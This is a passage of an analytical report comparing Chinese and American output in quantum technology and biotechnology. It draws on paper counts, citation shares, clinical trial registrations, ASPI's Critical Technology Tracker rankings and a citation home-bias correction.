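Parker and colleagues give no crossing years, but their totals and growth rates allow an estimate. If a country published *a* papers in 2011 and its output grew at a steady rate *g*, its ten-year total would be:

total = *a* × ((1 + *g*)¹⁰ − 1) / *g*

In quantum computing, American output grew by 10.8% a year from 2011 to 2019 and Chinese output by 14.1%. With these rates, the formula gives about 440 American and 360 Chinese papers in 2011. China was gaining on the United States by 3% a year, so it would have drawn level after six or seven years. In sensing, Chinese output grew by 23.8% a year and American output by 8.2%, so China would have caught up in about four years.

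| Field | Database | When China moved ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum communication | Web of Science | Before 2011 (estimate) |
| Quantum sensing | Web of Science | About 2015 (estimate) |
| Quantum computing | Web of Science | About 2018 (estimate) |
| The three branches together | Web of Science | By 2011 (estimate) |
| Quantum science, broadly defined (Okamura) | OpenAlex | By 2021 |

The data for 2020 are incomplete, but this shifts the estimates by less than half a year. The assumption of steady growth matters more, especially in computing, where the two countries were close throughout. It has little effect in communication, where the lead was large.

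Under the broad definition of quantum science, China's output overtook that of the United States about ten years later than it did in quantum communication, computing and sensing combined. This is probably because the United States long led in general physics, though Chinese addresses missing from OpenAlex may also have made the date appear later.

### Later counts

ITIF's *How Innovative Is China in Quantum?* (2024) reports these shares of the world's papers:

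| Branch | China, all papers | US, all papers | China, top 10% | US, top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | 38.0% | 12.5% | 31.5% | 16.7% |
| Computing | 22.8% | 21.3% | 15.0% | 33.9% |
| Sensing | 24.5% | 15.4% | 23.3% | 23.7% |

*The Quantum Index Report 2025* (Ruane, Kiesow and colleagues, 2025), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gives nearly the same figures for 2019 to 2023. China accounts for 23% of computing papers and the United States for 22%, while in communication China accounts for 39% and the United States for 12%. The MIT data come from a technology tracker run by an Australian think tank, and the close match suggests that ITIF's do too, so the two reports are probably not independent evidence.

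China is ahead in quantum computing in the MIT figures but slightly behind in Parker and colleagues' count. The counting method alone could explain the difference, because the MIT figures are fractional, meaning that countries share the credit for a jointly written paper. In Parker and colleagues' data, 48% of American computing papers had a foreign coauthor, compared with 29% of Chinese ones. If foreign coauthors received half the credit for those papers, China would lead by about 6,000 papers to 5,600.

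The American lead in highly cited papers on quantum sensing has almost disappeared. The most likely reason is China's rapid growth in the field, although the two studies may also define the field differently.

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, examined papers from across quantum science that were cited in 2025. American institutions had 35% of the top 10% of these papers and Chinese institutions had 23%, double China's share a decade earlier, according to The Quantum Insider's *U.S. Still Leads in Quantum Technology, But China is Closing the Gap* (2026). This measure responds slowly to change because researchers in 2025 were still citing many older papers. SCSP's own summary, *The Quantum Competition* (2026), describes the overall American lead in quantum technology as slight and eroding.

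### Quantum communication: the papers and the network

China built the world's largest quantum communication network during the years Parker and colleagues studied. According to ITIF, the project became a priority in 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance worried China's leaders. USCC, which advises the US Congress on China, also attributes the country's early lead in quantum communication to security aims.

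In 2016 China launched Micius, the first satellite for quantum science. A team under the physicist Pan Jianwei, at the University of Science and Technology of China in Hefei, used it to exchange quantum keys between Asia and Europe and to distribute entangled photons between points 1,200 kilometers apart, though at only about one pair a second. The longest distance over optical fiber, achieved by a team led from Austria, was 96 kilometers. A fiber line for quantum key distribution runs about 2,000 kilometers between Beijing and Shanghai and connects to a network of 46 nodes in Hefei.

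China's lead in quantum communication papers predates the network. By the estimate above, China published two and a half times as many as the United States in 2011, five years before the satellite's launch. From 2011 to 2019, Chinese output grew by 8.9% a year and American output by 8.6%, so the satellite brought no visible surge relative to the United States.

It is more plausible that the research made the network possible, as Ruane and colleagues suggest. Funding also came first. Pan and coauthors estimate that Chinese spending on quantum research rose from $30 million a year in 2006–2010 to $98 million a year in 2011–2015, then fell slightly.

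China also leads in quantum communication research outside QKD and quantum cryptography, with about 4,200 papers to the United States' 1,800.

The people who built the network also published many papers. Web of Science lists Pan's university under two locations, one with 307 communication papers and the other with 427. If no paper appears under both, the total is 734, well above the 558 from the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, which Parker and colleagues rank first in China.

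Paper counts are a poor measure of China's quantum network. The 2021 *Nature* article in which Pan's team described the combined satellite and fiber system added one paper to China's total, as much as a short theoretical paper would. The United States lags in building such networks partly by choice, given the security agency's view of QKD. American work has concentrated on research, and MIT counts 28 test beds for quantum networks in the United States and Europe.

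### Quantum computing and the companies

American companies such as Google and IBM have built many of the most advanced quantum computers, but companies write few of the papers. In Parker and colleagues' data, firms made up 9% of the American affiliations on computing papers and universities 78%. In 2019 Google reported that its 53-qubit processor had done a calculation beyond the reach of the best supercomputers, though the calculation had no practical use. Such a machine can take a large team years of work and yield only a handful of papers.

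China's strongest quantum computers came from a state laboratory. In 2021 Pan's group in Hefei described a 66-qubit processor that used 56 qubits for the same kind of calculation. Parker and colleagues thought that, if other scientists confirmed the result, China would be roughly level with the United States in that design but still behind in most others. ITIF judged in 2024 that American companies were well ahead in hardware and software.

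By 2021 American quantum start-ups had announced $1.28 billion in venture capital, while Parker and colleagues could find only $44 million for Chinese start-ups. Alibaba and Baidu have since closed their quantum laboratories and handed them to a university and a state-linked institute. ITIF thinks the government wanted more control, while other analysts blame the cost.

*The landscape of quantum technology companies in 2026* (2026) counts 189 active companies in the United States and 100 in China, up from 121 and 15 in a 2022 study. Such counts depend heavily on which companies qualify. Pan has complained about companies that sell "quantum skin care". A Chinese business report found more than 4,200 "quantum" firms in 2020, but Parker and colleagues judged that only 13 were doing meaningful research.

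Citations reflect the American position in quantum computing better than the number of papers does. *Quantum Machine Learning* (2025), a study of research that combines quantum computing with AI, counts 2,045 American papers and 1,781 Chinese ones. The American papers averaged 61 citations and the Chinese ones 21. A few famous papers can greatly raise such an average, but the United States also leads in the top 10% of quantum computing papers, a measure less sensitive to them.

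### Does secrecy hide research?

ITIF argues that China absorbs foreign research while holding back its own. It cites, among other evidence, the low share of Chinese quantum papers with foreign coauthors, which is 19% in quantum communication. A low share is weak evidence of secrecy, because a paper by an all-Chinese team in an international journal is as public as any other.

China is much more secretive about its spending. Parker and colleagues found estimates of the government's annual spending on quantum research ranging from $84 million to almost $3 billion. They think a widely quoted figure of $10 billion for the Hefei laboratory is a mistranslation of about $1 billion. ITIF's report also contains a $10 billion figure, for the satellite, the Beijing–Shanghai line and similar projects, which may be the same error.

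Military-backed quantum research appears in journals in both countries. China's National University of Defense Technology published 120 papers on quantum communication and 98 on quantum computing from 2011 to 2020. In the same period, the US Army helped fund 1,505 American quantum computing papers, and a US intelligence research agency helped fund 672. These figures don't measure how much work the same organizations kept secret, but they rule out a general ban on publishing.

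Companies also tend to publish less once a product seems close, because they patent their methods or keep them as trade secrets. In quantum computing, this probably leaves more American than Chinese work unpublished, because American companies do much more of the research than Chinese companies do.

Secret research could account for the gap in quantum communication only if the United States had left about 3,900 papers' worth of work unpublished over the decade, more than one and a half times what it published. That is hard to believe, because US military and security agencies have shown little interest in QKD.

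In computing and sensing, by contrast, about 300 papers would have been enough to change which country published more. Hidden military research is more likely in sensing than in computing, because quantum sensors can be used for navigation and to detect submarines. China's military says it already uses them to detect submarines. Parker and colleagues found no Chinese quantum sensor close to practical use, but they searched only public sources.

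## Biotechnology: laboratory research and clinical research

China overtook the United States in biotechnology in 2008 under a narrow definition of the field, or around 2022 if the field includes all of biology and medicine. In papers on health alone, the United States still led in 2023.

### What counts as biotechnology

Biotechnology is the use of living things, or parts of them such as genes and enzymes, to make products or solve practical problems. Genetic engineering changes an organism's DNA, and gene editing, a newer form of it, does so at a chosen place. Synthetic biologists design new genes, cells or biological systems. Bioprocessing uses living cells to make products such as insulin in bulk.

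Biotechnology is hard to separate from medicine because many modern drugs come from its techniques. Suppose a company engineers cells to produce an antibody, and a hospital then tests the antibody on cancer patients. A paper about the cells is clearly biotechnology, but one about the patients could be classed as biotechnology or medicine. American researchers publish heavily in medicine, so a definition of biotechnology that includes clinical papers favors the United States in the comparison.

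ITIF's figures for the number of Chinese biotechnology papers differ by a factor of about a thousand. *How Innovative Is China in Biotechnology?* (ITIF, 2024) counts 671 Chinese biotechnology papers from 2022 among the top 10% by citations, or about 13.4% of China's biotechnology papers, which implies a total of only about 5,000. *China’s Burgeoning Biopharmaceutical Competitiveness Demands a US Response* (ITIF, 2026) gives China 5.4 million biotechnology publications in 2024. That cannot be an annual number of biotechnology papers, because it is five times the number of papers China published in all the sciences that year, by the National Science Board's count.

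### How the definition moves the crossing year

The National Science Board's *Biotechnology R&D and Publications Output* (2025) defines biotechnology narrowly. Elsevier's software labels the papers in Scopus with concepts, and the Board counts those that fall under 24 biotechnology concepts. This leaves out many papers in which biotechnology is only a minor part.

NCSES also counts papers in biology and in health, so the definition can be widened using the same database and counting rule. All the figures below are fractional counts from Scopus for 2023. The figures for biology and health are each country's total multiplied by the field's share of that total, both as NCSES reports them.

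| Definition | China | United States | China moves ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biotechnology, 24 concepts | 87,109 | 17,649 | 2008 |
| Biological and biomedical sciences | 102,000 | 57,000 | 2018 or 2019 (estimate) |
| Biology and health sciences together | 237,000 | 213,000 | 2022 (estimate) |
| Health sciences alone | 135,000 | 156,000 | Not by 2023 |

Biology and health together made up 51.5% of 457,335 American papers and 26.5% of 898,949 Chinese papers in 2022, according to an earlier edition, NCSES's *Publication Output by Region, Country, or Economy and by Scientific Field*. These shares give an estimated total of about 235,500 papers for the United States and 238,200 for China.

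In 2021 the United States had about 244,500 papers in biology or health. To match that, China would have needed 32% of its papers to be in those fields, well above its share in 2022. China led by only about 1% in 2022, so a revision of the data could move the year it overtook the United States to 2023. In 2018 the United States was still far ahead, with roughly 212,000 papers to China's 118,000, based on the percentages in Instrument Business Outlook.

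The date for biology alone is less certain because it depends on the assumption that biology made up about the same share of China's papers in 2018 and 2019 as in 2022 and 2023.

Changing the definition alone therefore shifts the year in which China overtakes the United States by about fourteen years. Okamura found that China was ahead by 2021, which falls within this range, but used a different database and whole counting.

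### Why China led so early on the narrow definition

By the Board's narrow definition, the United States published 17,308 biotechnology papers in 2002 and China published 6,256. American output rose by 43% to about 24,800 in 2008, then fell to barely above its 2002 level by 2023. China passed the United States in 2008, so its output must have grown by about 26% a year or more from 2002. After 2008, its growth averaged at most 9% a year.

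In 2002 China was closer to the United States in biotechnology than in most fields. The United States published less than three times as many biotechnology papers as China, compared with more than four times as many papers in all the sciences. Biotechnology made up about 8% of China's papers and 5% of American ones. By 2023 the field's share of China's papers had risen only to about 9%, so most of the increase in China's biotechnology papers reflects the general growth of Chinese science.

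This specialization may go back to the 1980s. According to ITIF, the Chinese government built large biotechnology centers near Guangzhou and in Shanghai to bring research into production, and helped establish 11 laboratories at leading institutions to train scientists. National plans to develop a biopharmaceutical industry began around 2007, too late to explain a crossing in 2008.

The Board's definition also favors China. Although narrow, it covers much more than genes and cells. Materials research was the largest group of papers under the 24 concepts, ahead of general biotechnology, and in materials science as a whole, China published more than eight times as many papers as the United States in 2023.

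Under the same definition, India passed the United States in number of papers in 2022 and published 21,761 in 2023. This is one reason not to use the count to rank countries' biotechnology industries. Among the countries that report business spending on biotechnology research and development to the OECD, the United States ranked first in 2022 with $117 billion and France second with $6 billion. That comparison does not include China or India.

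### Genetic engineering, synthetic biology and other branches

China's lead varies across the branches of biotechnology. ITIF's 2024 study gives shares of the world's papers for 2023, using data from the Australian technology tracker that MIT also used for its quantum figures.

| Branch | China's share of papers | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic engineering | 27% | Second to the United States, with 28% |
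| Genetic sequencing and analysis | 33% | First |
| Biological manufacturing | 19% | First |
| New antibiotics and antivirals | 21% | Ahead of the United States |

The figures for genetic engineering are the closest guide to gene editing, which is part of that field. The two countries published almost the same number of papers, but the United States had 41% of the papers in the most-cited journals and China had 26%. In a later analysis of the tracker, ITIF reports that the United States led by less than ten percentage points among the most-cited papers. The gap may have narrowed, though ITIF describes the two groups of papers differently.

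The United States published more synthetic biology papers than China from 2012 to 2023. SCSP's *Synthetic Biology* counts 20,306 American papers, or 33.6% of the world's total, and 13,122 Chinese papers, or 21.7%. These totals don't show whether China overtook the United States in annual output during the period. For example, if American output had stayed level at about 1,700 papers a year while China's rose steadily from 200, China would have moved ahead in 2022 with the same totals. The Australian tracker already rates the risk of a Chinese monopoly in synthetic biology as high.

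Bibliometric researchers also disagree about which papers count as synthetic biology, partly because many scientists who redesign cells call their work genetic or metabolic engineering.

### Clinical trials

A clinical trial tests a treatment on people. Phase I trials mainly check safety in a small group, Phase II trials look for signs that the treatment works, and Phase III trials test it on many more patients. As with papers, comparing the number of trials by country requires a rule for assigning each one. A trial that an American company runs in Shanghai counts as Chinese if trials are assigned by location, but as American if they are assigned by company headquarters.

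By the broadest count, China has far more registered clinical trials than the United States. *Registered clinical trial trends evolved differently in East Asia*, which uses the World Health Organization's combined database of trial registries, finds 16,612 trials in China in 2023 and 9,100 in the United States. China's randomized trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance, were mostly domestic, while a larger share of American ones involved other countries.

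Registering a trial only records a plan to do the research, and some trials never finish. The registries also have gaps. The World Health Organization has issued guidance that registries should record completion dates, but TranspariMED, which campaigns for better trial reporting, says it is unclear when they will adopt the guidance.

The American registry alone gives the opposite result, with 192,401 trials for the United States and 51,329 for China since 2000, according to Herald Business. Cumulative totals favor the country that started earlier. Our World in Data's *Number of clinical trials* (2025) also notes that registration in the American registry is mandatory for trials in the United States but voluntary for those elsewhere. Many Chinese trials appear only in Chinese registries, so the World Health Organization's database is a much better basis for comparison.

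Trials of new drugs by companies are a smaller group, and in these the two countries are much closer.

| Measure | Year | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of trials started, by company headquarters | 2013 | 3% | 37% |
| Share of trials started, by company headquarters | 2023 | 28% | 29% |
| Share of trials of the most innovative drugs | 2016 | About 5% | 45% |
| Share of trials of the most innovative drugs | 2025 | 30% | 33% |

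The figures by headquarters come from ITIF's *We Must Win The Race For Global Biotech Innovation* (2024), and those for the most innovative drugs from ITIF (2026). China has probably gained further since 2023. China passed the United States in Phase I trials in 2025, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Clinical Trial Registrations Surpass 5,000 for First Time in 2025*, and accounted for a third of the Phase I to III trials that began worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, according to Clinical Trials Arena (2026).

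### New drug candidates

ITIF's 2026 report says that Chinese firms developed more than 1,250 new drugs in 2024 and American firms 1,440. Most of these must be drug candidates, meaning substances still in development that regulators have not yet approved, because regulators approve far fewer new drugs a year. The US Food and Drug Administration approved three Chinese drugs in 2023.

China had 7,141 drugs in development, 31.1% of the world's new drug pipeline, according to ITIF. That is close to its share of trials of the most innovative drugs. The count weighs a drug with a new mechanism the same as a small variation on an existing one, so it does not show which country's research is more original.

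The United States still leads China in international patent applications in biotechnology and pharmaceuticals, with 7,431 in 2025 compared with China's 4,595. China had 14 in 2000. These figures, also from ITIF's 2026 report, include applications that patent offices have yet to examine.

### Did papers or trials rise first?

China's output of biotechnology papers rose before its clinical trials did. By 2013 China had led in papers for five years on the narrow definition, yet its companies started only 3% of the world's trials. Even on the wide definition, China was closer to the United States in papers than in trials. In 2013 it published about 40% as many papers, assuming that biology and health made up the same share of its output as in 2018, while its companies started about one trial for every twelve started by American companies.

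The delay between China overtaking the United States in papers and catching up in trials also depends on the definition. On the narrow definition, China overtook the United States in papers in 2008 and reached near parity in company trials about fifteen years later, in 2023. On the wide definition, the two events were only about a year apart. If trials of every kind count, China may have overtaken the United States in trials before it did in papers on biology and health, since its lead in registered trials was already more than 80% by 2023.

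Changes in regulation and insurance better explain when the number of trials began to rise quickly. China cut the approval time for human trials from 501 days to 87, according to ITIF's 2026 report. China also began to accept foreign trial data, so companies no longer had to repeat whole studies there. Asimov Press' *China's Clinical Trial Boom* suggests that these reforms help explain why the number of trials rose from about 600 in 2017 to nearly 2,000 in 2023. ITIF's broader count rose from 2,979 in 2017 to 6,497 in 2021.

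Stanford's Center on China's Economy and Institutions (SCCEI) summarizes a study of another cause, China's expansion of insurance coverage for innovative drugs, which gave companies a larger market. The researchers compared trials in China and the United States before and after the expansion, controlling for several other explanations, including the growth of scientific publications, regulatory reform and the movement of skilled researchers. This is a stronger test than looking only at the order of events, because papers, trials and public funding were all rising over the same years.

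Growth in papers was therefore an early sign that China had the trained scientists and laboratories to develop drugs, but a poor guide to when it would do so. India will be a useful test, because it passed the United States in biotechnology papers in 2022 but still had fewer new drugs than either China or the United States two years later. If new drugs normally follow growth in papers by a decade or more, it is too early to expect India's position to change.

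Researchers publish the results of clinical trials after the trials end. China's boom in trials should therefore raise its count of health-science papers over the next few years, even if its laboratories produce no more papers than before.

### Research fronts

Each year the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Clarivate compare countries in active areas of research, which they call research fronts. A front is a group of highly cited papers that researchers often cite together. The 2025 edition covers 128 fronts in 11 broad fields. It draws on highly cited papers from 2019 to 2024, according to China Daily's *China narrows scientific research lead held by United States* (2025).

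The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *2025 Research Fronts Released* (2025) ranks the United States first in both biological sciences and clinical medicine. China is second in biological sciences but only among the top five in clinical medicine. Across all fields, the United States ranked first in more than half of the research fronts and China in more than 40%.

China had come first in just over 30% of fronts the year before. China Daily reported that the United States led in seven broad fields that year and in five in 2025. China took the lead in ecology and environmental sciences, and in the field that combines economics, psychology and other social sciences. The United States kept its lead in biology and medicine.

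This result is more persuasive because the academy is a Chinese state body with no obvious reason to favor the United States. But a ranking does not show the size of the lead, and the fronts cover only selected topics. The report also separates biology from agricultural, plant and animal sciences, where China ranked first. A paper on gene-edited rice could belong to either field, so part of China's biotechnology research may count toward its lead in agriculture instead of its standing in biology.

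### Does the United States still lead in biomedicine?

The American lead is clearest in medical papers with many citations. In 2022, 1.85% of American papers in health sciences were in the world's top 1% by citations, compared with 0.95% of Chinese ones. In biology the rates were 1.81% and 1.07%. Applying them to each country's papers for that year gives rough totals:

| Field | China, top 1% | United States, top 1% |
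|---|---|---|
| Health sciences | 1,200 | 3,200 |
| Biological and biomedical sciences | 1,190 | 1,170 |

These figures probably understate the American position, because NCSES measures citations with whole counting, while the totals used here are fractional. Even so, the American lead is large in health but small or nonexistent in biology. According to the Quincy Institute, the United States also leads in both biology and health in the Nature Index, which covers a selected group of journals.

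China is strong in highly cited papers on biotechnology more narrowly defined. In ITIF's small sample, the number of Chinese papers in the most-cited group rose from 139 in 2012 to 671 in 2022, while the number of American ones fell from 218 to 145. MERICS, a German think tank that studies China, finds in *Lab leader, market ascender* that China is ahead of the United States in some areas of biotechnology, judging by leading papers and international patents.

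American output is also shrinking. Between 2021 and 2023, the number of American papers fell by 11% in health sciences and 15% in biology. Part of the decline was probably a return to normal after a surge of COVID-19 research, but that does not fully explain the drop in biology, where the United States published fewer papers in 2023 than in 2010.

Broader assessments still put the United States narrowly ahead. NBC DFW reports that Harvard's Belfer Center gives it the lead in biotechnology, but considers China's chance of overtaking it there the most immediate among the five technologies in its index. *China closing in but US still leads in biotech innovation, survey finds* (Beasley, 2026) describes a poll of senior Americans in industry and universities, who considered China the clear leader in two of six areas, clinical development and supply chains. The poll covers only American opinion,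 but its result for clinical development agrees with the trial counts.

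## Most-cited papers: the Australian technology tracker and its critics

In the mid-2000s the United States led in highly cited papers in nearly every technology followed by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra. By 2021–2025 China led in almost all of them. ASPI publishes these rankings in its Critical Technology Tracker, the source of MIT's figures on quantum research and ITIF's on branches of biotechnology. The ranking method alone cannot explain gains as large as China's. But Chinese papers get an unusually large share of their citations from other Chinese papers, and correcting for this would put some of China's narrower leads in doubt.

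### How ASPI ranks countries

ASPI chose its technologies with the help of official lists, such as the Australian government's list of critical technologies, and wrote a separate Web of Science search for each one. It includes journal and conference papers but discards letters, book reviews and retracted papers. Wong Leung, Robin and Cave (2024), in *ASPI’s two-decade Critical Technology Tracker*, use small satellites to show why the searches are difficult to write. Engineers also call them microsatellites, but to geneticists a microsatellite is a stretch of repeating DNA, so the search has to exclude genetics papers.

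For each technology, ASPI ranks each year's papers by citations and keeps the top 10%. It credits these papers to countries by fractional counting. If an author has posts in both Beijing and Boston, ASPI splits that author's share equally between China and the United States. It then adds up each country's credits over five years and ranks the country with the highest total first.

In *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker*, Gaida, Wong-Leung and colleagues (2023) defend the use of citations by pointing to patents. Patents cite about 40% of the world's most-cited 1% of papers, but almost none of the papers in the bottom half. Gaida and colleagues decided against limiting the tracker to the top 1% because some technologies have too few papers. Their smallest search found 871 papers, so the top 1% would have been about nine.

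ASPI keeps its search terms secret so that nobody can write papers to suit them. This also prevents outsiders from verifying the results, some of which need checking. In synthetic biology, ASPI gives China 57.7% of the highly cited papers from 2019 to 2023 and the United States 13.1%. SCSP's count of all synthetic biology papers from 2012 to 2023 puts the United States well ahead. If both counts described the same field, American papers would have to be far less likely than Chinese ones to be highly cited, the reverse of the usual pattern in biology. More likely, the two searches found different research.

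The search for radar also seems to include many papers on other subjects, since it returned about 916,000 papers from 2003 to 2023, almost as many as the search for machine learning.

### The rankings since 2003

| Papers published | Technologies | China leads | US leads | High risk of Chinese monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–2007 | 64 | 3 | 60 | – |
| 2018–2022 | 44 | 37 | 7 | 8 |
| 2019–2023 | 64 | 57 | 7 | 24 |
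| 2020–2024 | 74 | 66 | 8 | 33 |
| 2021–2025 | 74 | 69 | 5 | 41 |

The Strategist, ASPI's commentary site, published the figures for 2020–2024 in 2025 and those for 2021–2025 on March 31, 2026, both in articles titled *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker*.

ASPI's list of technologies grew from 44 in March 2023 to 64 later that year and 74 in December 2025, according to its *Our Reports*. China led in eight of the last ten additions, which accounts for most of the apparent jump from 57 to 66 in the number of technologies it led. Among the same 64 technologies, China led in 52 in the 2018–2022 window, then in 57, 58 and 61 in the next three windows.

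The earliest figures are the least reliable, because some of the technologies barely existed. The search for distributed ledgers, the technology behind cryptocurrencies, found only one highly cited paper in its lowest year. Wong Leung and colleagues warn that in a new field one paper could separate second place from twentieth. But this affects only a few technologies, and every other count also shows a general American lead in those years. China's advance was well under way by 2013–2017, when it was ahead of the United States in 28 of the 64 technologies.

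A tally of first places also leaves out the size of each lead. It counts China's leads in electric batteries and quantum sensors equally, although in 2019–2023 China had 68.3% of the highly cited papers on electric batteries to the runner-up's 10.4%, and 24.1% of those on quantum sensors to the runner-up's 23.8%.

The choice of technologies also affects how many leads each country has. Of the 64 on the 2024 list, 30 belong to materials, energy or sensing, and only seven to biotechnology and medicine. Coatings, smart materials, composite materials and nanoscale materials are four separate entries, and China leads in all of them by a wide margin. The United States led in three of the seven biotechnology and medicine entries in 2019–2023. A list that divided medicine as finely as materials would probably have shown more American leads.

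Each five-year window shares four years with the one before, so the latest changes depend on adding 2025 and dropping 2020. ASPI published the new ranking only three months after the end of 2025, so papers from that January had little more than a year to gather citations, and papers from December had almost no time. The National Science Board waits at least two years for citations to accumulate. China's three newest leads are therefore provisional, especially since the United States had led all three only narrowly.

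### AI, quantum technology and biotechnology

The shares in this table are for 2019–2023. The crossing years refer to highly cited papers in a single year, smoothed with a five-year average. ASPI projected any crossing year after 2021 from the trend since 2010.

| Technology | Leader's share | Runner-up's share | China passes the US | Leader, 2021–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 36.5% | 15.4% | 2017 | China |
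| Advanced data analytics | 33.2% | 14.4% | 2017 | China |
| Adversarial AI | 31.1% | 19.5% | 2019 | China |
| Natural language processing | 24.8% | 24.1% | 2021 or 2024 | China |
| Quantum communication | 33.6% | 16.8% | 2011 | China |
| Quantum sensors | 24.1% | 23.8% | 2021 | China |
| Quantum computing | 33.6% | 15.9% | Not by 2030 | United States |
| Synthetic biology | 57.7% | 13.1% | 2016 | China |
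| Biological manufacturing | 28.5% | 10.3% | 2016 | China |
| Antibiotics and antivirals | 29.7% | 11.6% | 2017 | China |
| Genomic sequencing | 35.6% | 22.2% | 2019 | China |
| Genetic engineering | 37.0% | 29.0% | 2022 or 2027 | China |
| Vaccines and medical countermeasures | 26.4% | 14.0% | Not by 2030 | United States |

In 2019–2023, China already led in every technology here except natural language processing (the branch of AI behind chatbots), quantum computing, genetic engineering and vaccines. Adversarial AI is research on attacking and defending AI systems.

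Wong Leung and colleagues give two different years for China overtaking the United States in natural language processing, and two for genetic engineering. In both cases, the earlier year appears in their discussion and the later one in their summary of all 64 technologies. China has the highest total for 2021–2025 in the newest ranking, so it must have beaten the United States in at least one of those years. In genetic engineering, this means it did so by 2025, two years before the later projection. ASPI also refreshed its whole dataset in December 2025, so some of the change may come from revised data.

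The United States still leads in quantum computing, vaccines, atomic clocks, neuroprosthetics (devices that replace lost functions of the nervous system) and geoengineering (deliberate changes to the climate). These were among the eight technologies in which it led in 2020–2024, according to Asia Times. It then lost the lead to China in the other three, which were natural language processing, genetic engineering, and nuclear medicine and radiotherapy.

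The American share of highly cited papers on quantum computing was about twice China's in 2019–2023. American output of these papers began to climb steeply in 2016 and China's in 2020, around the time Google and IBM were competing to build the most powerful machine. The Quantum Insider reports that the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) also finds American researchers and companies dominant in quantum error correction, the methods needed to correct errors in a large quantum computer.

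In quantum research, China passed the United States in total papers before it did so in highly cited ones. Parker and colleagues' data suggest that it took the lead in all papers on quantum sensing in about 2015, while ASPI dates its lead in highly cited papers to 2021. In quantum computing, China had probably caught up in total papers by about 2018 but remains far behind in the most cited. AI looks similar, though the definitions differ more. Min and colleagues date China's lead in all AI papers to 2014, three years before ASPI's date for highly cited machine learning papers.

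ASPI added computer vision and generative AI to its list in 2025, and China leads both.

### The "monopoly risk" rating

ASPI also rates how far research on each technology is concentrated in one country. It rates the risk of a monopoly as high if the leading country has at least three times as many highly cited papers as its nearest rival and at least eight of the world's top ten institutions. The risk is medium if the country has at least twice as many papers and at least five of the ten institutions, and low otherwise. In genomic sequencing, China had nine of the top ten institutions in 2019–2023 but only 1.6 times as many highly cited papers as the runner-up, so ASPI rated the risk low.

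The risk of a Chinese monopoly in machine learning was medium in the same period, with nine of the top ten institutions in China and a ratio of 2.4. In the latest edition the risk is high, as it is for advanced data analytics and brain-computer interfaces. The rule also applies to American leads. The risk of an American monopoly in quantum computing was medium, with seven of the top ten institutions in the United States and a ratio of 2.1.

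The result depends partly on how ASPI groups countries and institutions. It normally ranks the members of the European Union separately. Wong Leung and colleagues note that counting the EU as one country would put it second in 30 of the 64 technologies and shrink China's margin over its nearest rival, which can change a rating. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, with about 113 institutes, counts as a single institution, while the University of California has counted as several since 2024. Splitting the academy in the same way could put more Chinese institutions in the top ten, or fewer if its institutes were too small to qualify alone.

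"Monopoly" is also a misleading word for a large share of published papers. A company with a monopoly can refuse to sell, but a laboratory in Ohio can read a Chinese paper as easily as a laboratory in Shanghai can. The rating does reflect a concentration of people who know how to do the work, and other countries cannot acquire that expertise just by reading the papers.

### The top 1% across all sciences

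Wagner and colleagues' *China now publishes more high-quality science than any other nation* (2023), which covers all sciences, gives China a much smaller lead than ASPI's rankings do. By its count, China had 6% more papers among the most-cited 1% in 2019 than the United States, and 39% more than the European Union.

This count did not adjust for differences in citation habits between fields, but by 2022 China had more top papers with or without that adjustment. The National Science Board's adjusted rates for that year were 1.3% for China and 1.7% for the United States. Multiplying them by each country's total output gives about 11,700 top papers for China and 7,800 for the United States. The totals include some conference papers, to which the rates do not strictly apply. Excluding those papers would eliminate China's lead only if they made up at least a third of the Chinese total, even if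 the American total included none.

An American paper was still more likely than a Chinese one to be among the most-cited 1%. China had more papers in that group because it published about twice as many overall.

Wagner and colleagues also tested whether Chinese researchers were mainly imitating others. They treated a more varied mix of disciplines in a paper's references as a sign of novelty. By this measure, Chinese research was as innovative as that of other leading countries. The test is rough, since a paper can draw on many disciplines and still find nothing new.

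China published the most papers in the top 10% by citations in 66 of the 74 technologies ASPI tracks. Yet across all 74, more researchers with papers in the top 10% work in the United States than in any other country. The United States also has the most researchers with papers in the top 1%, and China is only slightly ahead of the European Union on that measure.

One reason may be that ASPI can follow only authors who list their degrees and jobs on ORCID, a public register of researchers. If researchers in China are less likely to fill in their profiles, the sample undercounts them. The overall figures also combine all the technologies, so large American groups in a few could outweigh narrower Chinese leads in many others.

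### Citations from Chinese papers

In *Paper tiger?*, Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2025) measured the share of a country's citations that comes from its own researchers. They traced 202 million citations from papers in Web of Science to 3.75 million articles published from 2000 to 2021 in 461 leading English-language journals across 20 scientific fields. China received 57.2% of its citations from within the country, compared with 37.1% for the United States and 26.8% for India.

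A large country will naturally cite itself often, because it writes many of the papers that could do the citing. Qiu and colleagues therefore compared each country's home share of citations, *h*, with its share of the world's papers, *p*. If researchers paid no attention to nationality, the two would be equal. The difference is the home bias:

home bias = *h* − *p*

China's home bias was 42.3 percentage points, the largest of any country. Iran and India came next with 23.2, and the United States had 15.9. China's bias was the largest in 18 of the 20 fields. China's bias was 28.5 points for articles from 2000 and has grown steadily since, while other countries' biases have stayed about the same.

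To correct the rankings, Qiu and colleagues reduced each country's home citations to the number expected without any bias. If *C* is a country's total number of citations, this works out as:

adjusted citations = *C* × (1 − home bias)

| Country | Citations, 2000–2021 | Home share | Share of papers | Home bias | Adjusted citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 81 million | 37.1% | 21.2% | 15.9 points | 68 million |
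| China | 16.9 million | 57.2% | 14.9% | 42.3 points | 9.8 million |

Before the correction, China ranked second in citations, ahead of the United Kingdom (13.8 million) and Germany (12.2 million). The correction moved it to fourth, behind both, and from 14th to 20th in citations per paper.

These totals cover 22 years, so they are a poor guide to who leads now. China's share of the articles in these journals rose from 1.1% to 25.8% over the period. By 2021 China was the largest publisher in seven of the 20 fields, and the United States was the largest in the other 13. Most of China's articles are recent and have had less time to be cited.

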